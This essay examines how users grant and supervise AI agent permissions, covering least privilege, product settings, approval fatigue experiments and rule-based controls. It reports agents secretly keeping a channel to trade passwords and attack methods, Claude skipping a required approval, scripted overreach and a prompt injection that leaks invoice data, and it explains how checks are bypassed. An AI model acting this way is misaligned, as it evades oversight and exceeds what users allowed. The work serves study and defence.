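Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an example of this persistence from OpenAI's internal tests that year. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another in OpenAI's systems, and they used it to exchange passwords and methods of attack. Researchers dealing with a server outage accidentally deleted these messages, unaware that the agents were using the system this way. The agents set up a new channel in less than two days and went back to sharing what they knew. Nobody had told them to stop, so they were not defying an order. But removing one route had very little effect while the agents still had their goal and other ways to pursue it.

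The traveller can make a refusal clearer by naming the result she wants to avoid, such as "leave every message in the mailbox, whatever method you use." This is better than just saying no, but it is still an instruction. If losing the messages would be serious, she should also remove the agent's ability to delete them, including through the browser, or end the task.

### What clear instructions can do

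Instruction limits can still work despite these incidents. Yue's worked on her test inbox, where the agent made suggestions and waited. IMDA also treats instructions as one of the main influences on an agent's autonomy, because an agent told to follow a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one told to use its own judgement. Its suggested controls include prompting the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, and to summarise its understanding and ask for clarification before it starts. If the agent replies that it will "delete all newsletters", the traveller can correct it before it deletes any.

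Software developers already use written limits a good deal. Salerno and colleagues cite research which found that developers often copy and adapt skills, a kind of add-on that OpenClaw also uses, but largely keep the restrictions on the agent's behaviour. Other developers write privacy and accountability requirements into files that their agents read. This is good evidence that people find such limits worth writing, but it does not show how often agents obey them.

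The three incidents don't provide that figure either. They made the news because something went wrong, and nobody reports the inboxes that agents tidied as instructed. Only Yue is known to have stated a limit that her agent then broke. To measure reliability, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without a stated limit, and count how often it took the forbidden action. Some tasks would need to be long enough to trigger compaction, because a short test could give researchers the same false confidence that Yue got from her small inbox.

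Until the traveller has such figures for her own agent, she can keep conditions closer to those in which Yue's instruction worked. She could give the agent fifty messages at a time, starting a new conversation for each batch and repeating the limit at the beginning. Compaction would then be less likely to remove her instruction, but the risks from ambiguity and prompt injection would remain. This may be enough protection for newsletters that she can easily restore from the archive, but for her contracts and bank account she needs a limit that does not depend on the model following it.

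## Permission settings and what people choose

A permission can protect the traveller's contracts only if it doesn't allow the agent to delete them. This is an example of what security engineers call least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. They also argued that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it, so that a forgotten setting results in too little access rather than too much.

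For the inbox and the airport ride, least privilege would mean letting the agent read and archive recent mail, make one payment of up to $60 and give her address to one ride company. These permissions would all end on Friday. In practice, she grants broader permissions, and they often last longer than the task.

### How an agent gets access

A consumer agent often reaches email through an account connection. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the user chooses an app, signs in to the company that provides the account, and reviews the services and permissions requested. If the user agrees, the email provider typically issues a token, a digital key that lets ChatGPT use the account without the password. The provider checks each request against the access the user granted. Some providers let users include related services in the same step, so if the traveller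 does not read the list, she could connect her calendar and files along with her mail.

ChatGPT also has its own permission setting, which determines when it must ask her before using the connection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing this setting does not disconnect the app or revoke access the provider has already granted. To end that access, she has to disconnect the account.

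Desktop agents usually ask for access to a folder. If a user gives an agent access to her documents folder so that it can find a boarding pass, it can also read the tax returns stored there. She could move the boarding pass to a separate folder, but she would have to find it herself first, which is part of the agent's job.

A browser session can give an agent much more. When someone signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, and whoever controls that browser can generally do what the account holder can. Since 2 December 2026, Dots have been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Once the user approves the sign-in, the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. If she approves a sign-in on Monday to check one bill,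 the Dot may still have access to the account on Tuesday.

OpenAI says its model does not see the password when the user stores it in 1Password, a password manager. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse does not see real credentials either. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick the agent into revealing a password. But an agent already signed in to a shop does not need the password to place an order.

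Programming agents get much of their access through the shell, a program that runs typed commands. Users can write allow-rules that name the commands an agent may run without asking. These rules are the most precise controls many users have, but people often write them very broadly, according to Claude Code's figures.

### Why the right minimum is hard to know

A phone app's developer knows in advance that a map will need the user's location, but an agent works out what it needs as it goes along. The traveller might grant access only to her mail, and the agent might then find that the airline's message links to an itinerary in her online storage. The ride company might also ask for a phone number. She could not have listed these requirements on Monday, because the agent had not yet read the message or chosen a ride company.

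Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that this undermines both of the usual ways to ask for permission. At installation, it is too early for the user or the agent to know which data a task will involve. Requests during the task come at the right time, but an agent may need so much data that the interruptions defeat the purpose of using an agent. The tools an agent calls can also mislead it about what data they need. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty or malicious booking tool asks for a passport number for a domestic flight.

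Wu and colleagues asked 205 adults in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data, with four options: always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In five of the decisions, the assistant asked for some data that the task did not require. Every question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

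No participant got every request right, and only 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data. Sharing too much was considerably more common than sharing too little. At least once, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data and 91.1% withheld data the task needed.

Participants' mistakes depended on the type of data. They handled meeting details appropriately 98.4% of the time, but they shared the name of an online workspace unnecessarily in 88.9% of cases, probably because they weren't sure whether the tool needed it. They were much more careful with identity documents, withholding passport information 54% of the time. When they wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it in about 78% of cases. A consent prompt is therefore of limited use if the person reading it doesn't know what data the task requires.

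The participants were sharing imaginary data, and the researchers had first asked them about their privacy concerns to make them think carefully. In a real task, sharing data would have carried more risk, but participants would also have had a reason to share it, such as needing to book a ride. The researchers decided what counted as appropriate from a list of the data each tool needed. The study would therefore count someone as withholding too much if she chose to type in her own passport number rather than let an agent fetch it, even though that is a reasonable choice.

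Wu and colleagues propose a model that learns each user's preferences and makes some of these decisions for them. It predicted participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy. Even if it performed as well in real use, it would get about one decision in seven wrong. Because it learns from people's choices, it can also learn to share too much.

### Five agents tested in early summer

Researchers have proposed many other ways to set permissions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary from user to user. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the request or its context instead of asking for them. Others use formal languages, which are more precise but which few non-experts could write.

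Twelve of the systems enforce permissions through ordinary software or by asking the user, rather than leaving the decision to a model. Eleven define their rules in a mathematically precise form. None fully does both while requiring little work from the user. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. This is a serious omission because users may not realise they have granted too much until they see what the agent does with it.

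Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each agent with a new account and, where its settings allowed, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They tried tasks under every available setting, then revoked the access and tried the tasks again.

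The researchers could not revoke access to a folder in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work on a user's own computer. A new session started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and regained their access, including permission to delete files, when the researchers reopened them. As far as they could tell, users could remove this access only through the computer's own security settings, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

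The Claude chatbot let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". A record in the browser showed that it had marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

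The user had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee she would be asked for approval, but a model decided whether to ask her. This is a problem even though an unsent draft does little harm and someone who asks for a draft has arguably approved it. She could not turn off this hidden check without blocking the tool entirely. Codex also offered review by a model, but as a visible option that was off by default. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not choose it for editing files without also having it for sending email.

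ChatGPT's ordinary chat was stricter. It asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Agent mode, which operated a browser on OpenAI's computers, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking permission, although ordinary chat required permission for the same access. A user could therefore set up ordinary chat to ask every time and then lose that protection by switching to agent mode.

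Two researchers made these findings using products whose inner workings they could not see, and an agent that relies on a model for approval may behave differently on another day. The findings are strong evidence that the gaps existed, since one clear failure shows that a setting does not always work as labeled, but they do not show how often ordinary users encountered these gaps. A survey of 18 web agents by Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang, which Michael and Roesner cite, found similar problems, including permissions that were too coarse and options for revoking access that were missing or deceptive.

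### Controls available in late 2026

Some of these products have changed since June. By late August, ChatGPT's settings for connected apps ranged from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". Between them were "Allow read actions", which lets ChatGPT read data without asking but requires approval for changes, and "Allow low-risk actions". Users can now approve actions in advance, which Michael and Roesner could not do. The options depend on the app and account. The standard account-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", so users have to choose it for an individual app or account where it is available.

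"Allow read actions" is close to least privilege while the agent searches the traveller's inbox for her flight. It is less convenient for archiving 140 newsletters, since each change may need approval. "Allow low-risk actions" would interrupt her less, but she would have to accept ChatGPT's judgement of risk. OpenAI's examples of actions that can require more review include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. She can also give two accounts different settings, such as a strict one for work mail and a looser one for an address that receives mostly advertising.

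OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index still lists agent mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises users to enable only the apps that a task needs, clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions and avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." This advice relies on users to practice least privilege themselves. It may work well for someone who remembers it every time, but it doesn't protect a user who forgets it in a hurry.

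Users can pause a Dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules for a user's preferences and a separate check before a Dot acts. Xcelcor recommends that, before approving a login, users check which websites a Dot may open and which password manager it can use. Restricting the websites is probably more useful for the traveller, because it would keep the Dot off her bank's website even if she had saved the password for it.

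Muse separates permission to read from permission to change things, and users can limit a permission to a particular task or service, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Fast Company Middle East reports that Muse asks before sending an email or buying something. As described, these controls are among the closest matches to least privilege in consumer agents. But fine-grained settings help only if people can foresee what each one covers. Robb, whose Muse sent a buyer to his house, says he had allowed it to reply to Marketplace messages.

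Claude now asks users for approval less often. On 22 October, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An automated check now openly replaces the user's decision on most actions, the kind of substitution that Michael and Roesner had found behind "Needs approval". It is still unclear whether a Cowork user can remove an old session's access to a folder.

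When Google launched Gemini Agent in November 2025, it said the agent would ask for confirmation before critical actions, such as making purchases or sending messages, and that users could take over at any time.

At work, someone else may choose these settings. Organisations can build shared agents in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions that change data need human approval by default. The person who builds the agent can alter this. An employee who uses the agent then relies on a colleague's choice of permissions as well as her own.

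### What Claude Code users chose

People do not always choose narrow permissions when they are available. The best figures on their choices come from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad.

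A narrow rule might let the agent list the names of files in a folder without asking, but still require approval to open or delete them. The broad rules name an interpreter, such as Python, which is a program that runs whatever code it receives. If a user allows every command that begins with "python", the agent can write a short program that deletes the folder, reads stored passwords or uploads a document, and run it without approval. Blocking the shell's delete command would not stop the agent from deleting files, because a Python program can delete them without using that command.

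Such a rule looks narrower than it is because it names only one program. A programmer who has approved the same harmless test twenty times in an afternoon may well add the rule to save time, without thinking about what else Python can do. The traveller would make a similar choice if she got tired of approving car searches and let an agent use her browser for anything.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about 24% of all users had a very broad rule. Either way, many users had given the agent almost complete freedom in the shell.

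Some people also turned the checks off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A few heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and the 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once, perhaps for a harmless command.

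Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with automatic review, so it had an interest in showing that the old settings worked badly. The figures are still credible evidence because they come from settings people used, not from survey answers. It is less clear whether the choices were reckless, because some of the sessions without checks may have run in a sandbox, where a mistake does little harm, and the figures don't separate those from sessions on a computer full of private files.

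Non-expert users do not necessarily choose even broader permissions than programmers. They are unlikely to write shell rules, and they may be more nervous about an unfamiliar product. In Wu and colleagues' study, people who knew AI better and used it more tended to share more data. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with people starting cautiously and relaxing their settings as the agent proves useful. However, a non-expert who clicks "Always allow" may have no way to tell what that exposes, while a programmer has the knowledge to work it out if she stops to think.

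### Optional protection and the effect of defaults

Self-hosted agents leave even more decisions to the user. Someone who installs OpenClaw has to decide where it runs, who can reach it and whether to turn on the sandbox. An agent that serves one person rarely needs to be visible from the public internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, counted more than 21,000 publicly visible OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, about two months after the project's release.

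A stranger can't necessarily control a visible installation, since it may still require a secret code. The proportion of users who made this mistake can't be worked out from the count, which leaves out every installation the scan could not see, and nobody knows how many of the owners were non-experts. Still, thousands of people put a new and powerful agent within reach of attackers. Some may have been trying to be careful, since IMDA recommends using a rented cloud machine, which is often reachable from the internet unless its user closes it off.

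OpenAI runs its own agents of this kind in sandboxes, gives them separate identities, and uses automatic review and monitoring tools. A company can assign engineers to build and maintain these protections, but an individual who installed OpenClaw over a weekend has to know that each one exists before deciding whether to use it.

Two-factor authentication offers better evidence of what happens when protection is optional. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. It was free on both Google and Twitter and took a few minutes to set up. Google had offered it to all its users since 2011, but in January 2018 Google engineer Grzegorz Milka told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it. Twitter reported that only 2.3% of its active accounts used it in the second half of 2020.

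In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification automatically. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people, and it reported that compromises of their accounts had fallen by half. No campaign to persuade users had enrolled nearly as many. The evidence that this improved security is weaker, because Google compared the same accounts before and after the change and did not report a control group. It also started with people whose accounts already had a backup method, such as a recovery phone number, so other users might benefit less.

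The low uptake is the part of this comparison that best applies to agents. Fewer than one in ten people switched on a well-known protection for their main email account, so it would be unwise to expect most people to find and adjust the settings for each app, folder and website an agent can use. If a product starts with broad access, many users will probably leave it that way.

Google's success with its default carries over less well to agent permissions. Two-factor authentication has an obvious safe setting, and a user who has entered the code can do everything she could before, whereas a restrictive permission takes away something the agent might need. If the traveller's email tool starts with deletion switched off, she is protected until she wants to delete something and has to switch it on. The Claude Code figures suggest that many people in that position would choose the option that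 stops the agent from asking again. A default would protect her better if the permission expired with the task, because she could let the agent delete one batch of newsletters without leaving it able to delete her contracts the following week.

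## Approving actions one at a time

If the traveller leaves deletion switched on, she can still make the agent ask before it deletes anything. This will save her contracts only if she notices that they are among the files to be deleted, which she may miss if she is packing and has already answered forty other requests that evening.

### What a prompt shows

A typical permission prompt names a tool and gives either a short description of the action or the exact command, with buttons to allow or deny it. The user has to work out what will change, whether she can reverse it, and whether it belongs to the task she set. She can tell most of this from "Book a car for 6:45 am, $54", but almost none of it from a request to run a program. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

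The same paper analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and lists users' review of the agent's actions as a factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A few reports involved both.

Even when a request is easy to read, the user can miss a danger introduced in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool, the auditor is the right recipient and the file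 name is ordinary, so she has no reason to refuse unless she knows where the contents came from. The traveller could have the same problem with a file called itinerary.pdf if the agent had added a scan of her passport to it.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help people reject unsafe requests. They asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3%. A third saw all of this plus the user's original restriction and a full history of the agent's steps, and approved 32.5%. The last group had the same facts as the third, but the prompt combined them into a statement of the result: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the action would send it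 to the auditor. This group approved 24.2%.

More information made a large difference. The benefit of arranging it well is less certain, since the last two groups differed by only ten approvals out of 120, and the researchers' estimate is compatible with no difference. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The fuller prompts also took longer to review. The median decision took about 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the best one. At 33 seconds each, a hundred requests would take almost an hour.

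### Repetition and attention

Security researchers studied similar problems for years before AI agents existed. In 2012, the last page before installing an Android app listed the permissions the app requested, and users could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users, and interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Of the 24 interviewees whose attention the researchers could assess, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. Three of those who ignored it said, without being asked, that they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such a list, so users had many chances to get used to skipping it.

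Many of those who looked at the permissions would still have misunderstood them. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android displayed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. The lists still protected a minority of users, since a fifth of the people interviewed could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

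Browser warnings have a better record. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored between 7% and 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, depending on the browser and the threat. But Chrome users ignored 70.2% of warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity. The malware and fraud warnings were nearly always correct, whereas identity warnings often appeared because a harmless site was set up badly. Chrome users dismissed the most common identity error most often and most quickly, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. This fits the idea that false alarms teach people to stop reading warnings, although the errors differed in other ways too.

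An agent's permission prompts are closer to the identity warnings than to malware warnings, which appear because the browser has evidence of danger. A permission prompt generally appears because the action belongs to a class, such as sending or deleting. The user wants most actions in that class, so the prompt itself gives her very little reason to worry.

Making approval more laborious may not help. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past an identity warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. Linked explanations did little either, since Chrome users opened them for only 1.6% of identity warnings.

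In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain scans in which people's response to a security warning had already fallen by the second showing and kept falling with each repetition.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured how habituation affects behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from what they believed was an independent app store. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and checked that they knew this list. About a third of the requests included one of these permissions. The students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those whose permission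 requests always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose requests kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

These students knew exactly what to look for, had been warned that they might lose course credit, and saw fewer than five requests a day on average. By contrast, one programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The students' responses partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to stop the decline.

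People who are used to seeing a dialog can also miss a change in its text. *Your Attention Please* (2013), by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes dialogs designed to highlight the most important information or briefly delay a dangerous choice. According to a summary of that paper's results by Vance and colleagues, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the text had changed after a rapid series of repetitions. The habit can also spread from harmless notifications to security warnings that look like them. This matters for agents because a prompt to list files and a prompt to delete them may differ by only a word or two.

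### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how many dangerous commands people approve under these conditions.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

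The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automatic review, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. This rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic reports that the review blocked 800 commands that testers missed and that testers caught six that the review missed, which means both caught the same 137.

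| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automatic review would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for automatic review alone. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the model missed, or about 5%, so those commands were apparently hard for people as well.

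Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have brought habits from their everyday work, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger. A rest between sessions would not solve most of the problem.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, while its earlier article gave a figure of 93%. Anthropic says the 97% figure suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

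The approval rate is weak evidence of this on its own. Suppose that 5 out of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would deny only those five and approve 99.5% of prompts, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. A user with a 97% approval rate denies 30 prompts, and at least 25 of those must be safe. She may have denied the safe ones because she wanted the agent to do the job differently. Her 30 denials could include all five dangerous prompts or none of them. If she denied 30 prompts at random, she would catch 0.15 dangerous ones on average.

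The 97% rate also excludes actions that run without a prompt. These include Python commands when the user has already allowed all of them, and any action in a session started with prompts turned off.

Users are much more willing to turn down a plan than a permission prompt. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that people engage when an agent asks them something they can judge. Plans are in ordinary language, come up less often, and concern what users want, which they know better than anyone. IMDA's advice to let people edit a plan before work starts makes sense for the same reason.

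But users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. A plan can also omit the harmful step. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, when the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. A plan that said only "clean up old branches" would have looked right to that user.

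### A thousand prompts

The catch rates from the experiment are more useful than the approval rate. With the same assumption of 5 dangerous prompts in 1,000, they give these averages:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.85 | 4.15 |
| Testers, overall | 13.6% | 0.68 | 4.32 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 |
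| Automatic review | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 |

At the testers' overall rate, a user has a 48% chance of approving all five. Automatic review does far better but still has a 44% chance of letting at least one through.

The rate of five dangerous prompts in 1,000 is invented, because Anthropic does not report the real rate. If it were one in 1,000, all the figures for stopped and approved actions would be a fifth as large. The calculation also assumes that real dangers are as easy to spot as the commands in the experiment, and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. But a user who has just stopped her agent from deleting a folder will probably read the next few requests closely. Finally, the table counts approvals, which don't all cause lasting damage, since some dangerous commands fail and a backup can undo others.

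Based on the rows for testers, the traveller would stop 0.6 more of the dangerous actions if she split the 1,000 prompts into short sessions, and stayed as alert as the testers were at the start, than if she answered them all while tired. She would gain more by removing the agent's permission to delete.

### How well the result holds up

The experiment comes from the same article as the figures on users' settings, so Anthropic's interest in replacing prompts is relevant here too. The company built the automatic review to block destructive and irreversible commands, but its article does not list the ones that testers saw. It also omits how many safe commands the testers and the automatic review each blocked, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

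Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a programming agent's commands against the clock. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but they did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands in only 20.8% of plays. Some players caught every threat by blocking every command.

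The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe an older study in which 53% of participants clicked through a browser warning on a bank's website. Among those using their own passwords, only 36% did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting influenced them to click through. Real users have their own files to lose, so they may catch more than the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands. However, they also have deadlines and no researcher evaluating them. Even if they caught three times as many, they would still approve about three out of five.

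Each tester saw only one swapped command. With more than a thousand testers, the average is precise to within about two percentage points either way, but a single decision per person can't show whether some people are reliably good at spotting a swap. The fall from 17% to 5% compares people who saw the command early with other people who saw it late. The comparison is fair if the vendor chose the moment at random. If not, part of the fall could come from differences between the groups, since people who reach a fiftieth prompt may click faster than others. Vance and colleagues followed the same students over time and also found a decline, which makes fatigue the likelier explanation.

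Swapping in a single dangerous command also makes a test more like real use, where dangerous requests are rare. About a third of the commands in Wauters's game were threats, and players missed about a third of those. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and people with a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of those. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and approved it 86.4% of the time. People probably look harder when they expect trouble, but these studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much rarity matters. Wauters notes that his players knew they were being tested and that threats are much less common in everyday work.

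Willison, a programmer who has often warned about attacks on agents, accepted that constant requests for approval do not lead to safe behaviour. He also noted that automatic review would still have allowed 11% of the harmful actions. The experiment is good evidence that developers miss most dangerous commands when they approve them one at a time. It is weaker evidence of the exact proportion, and it did not test people who use agents to manage email or book cars. Those users would be worse at recognising a dangerous command but better at noticing a car booked for the wrong day.

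### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues also asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They based their survey on answers that recurred in their interviews and distributed it through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media. Of the 107 people who answered this part, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

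Some practitioners probably overrate themselves, but comparing the 47.7% who reported careful reading with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught does not establish this. The two studies involved different people, and someone can read a command carefully without realising what it does. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent then did another. The survey results also depend a good deal on the wording of the question, since 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, far more than reported careful reading. The respondents were volunteers, who may care more about permissions than most users do.

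Most practitioners (76.6%) said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it would help the traveller if the agent openly asked to delete her contracts. But it would not help with report.csv, where the request was expected and looked harmless.

In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third interviewee became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

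Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, and that irreversible actions should carry stronger warnings or need extra confirmation. The traveller could then approve archiving newsletters at a glance and save her attention for deletions and payments. Akhawe and Felt's results suggest that the information has to be in the prompt itself, because hardly anyone opens a link to read more. Their results also suggest that an extra click alone may do very little.

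They also warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants, since she may just be tired or in a hurry. Many prompts offer a "don't ask again" button, which people are most likely to want when they are unlikely to be reading the prompts. Clicking it can turn a request the user has barely read into a standing rule for all similar requests that follow. She might choose better if she set her rules before the task began, an approach Yan tested with non-expert users.

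## Standing rules written by non-experts

With permission prompts, the traveller has to make decisions while she is packing. A standing rule lets her decide once, beforehand, for every action of the same kind. But she can only write rules about things she recognises, such as spending money or deleting something. Her email service might give the agent tools with names like "batch_modify" and "purge_thread", and her calendar, bank and ride company all add their own. She has no reason to know what these tools do, and the list changes whenever she connects another account.

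Yan therefore based the rules on the consequences of actions. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. If the traveller chooses "never" for deletion, that applies to her mailbox, her calendar and any service she connects later.

### From a tool call to a rule

To apply such rules, software has to work out which category each tool belongs to. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which a service sends the agent a list of its tools, with each one's name, description and accepted inputs. Yan's program intercepts this list and passes it to a language model, which labels each tool by the type of action, any sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. For example,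 a tool that only reads bank statements is labeled as handling financial data, so a rule about private information can cover it.

The program stores these labels. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary software finds the matching rules and allows the call, blocks it or shows a prompt. If a tool can both send and delete, and the traveller allows sending but never deletion, the software applies the stricter rule. If no rule matches or the model's labels were uncertain, the software shows her a prompt.

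Ordinary software enforces the rules, but a model determines which tools they cover, and it makes mistakes. To measure these mistakes, Yan had three people label 120 tools, many of them deliberately ambiguous or high-stakes. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model matched the people's label for the main type of action 90% of the time, but their full set of action labels only 69% of the time.

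Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Prompting the user when the model was unsure reduced missed tools from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Prompting could not catch much more because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level that triggers a prompt. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them got different action labels on different runs.

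An agent can get around a rule that misses even one tool. If the traveller's agent has five tools that can delete, and her rule has an independent 14% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 53%. Her real risk may be lower, since Yan deliberately chose hard tools, or higher if someone writes a misleading tool description, which Yan did not test.

Browsers are a particular problem because the labels describe what a tool can do in general, and a browser can do almost anything. If the model labels the browser as able to delete, a "never" rule for deletion blocks the whole browser, including the search for a car. If the model leaves that label out, the agent can delete her mail through the browser. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

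### A simulated day with 18 actions

For the main experiment, Yan avoided these errors by assigning every action to a category by hand. The participants were US residents who worked outside the software industry. Yan recruited them through UserTesting, an online research panel, on 4 and 5 August 2026, and paid them $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After exclusions, 113 participants remained.

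They all supervised the same assistant through a scripted day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and wrapping up trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride and messaging a roommate. The other seven, ranging from phoning the airport to reading private messages, were overreach that the assistant attempted without any prompt injection.

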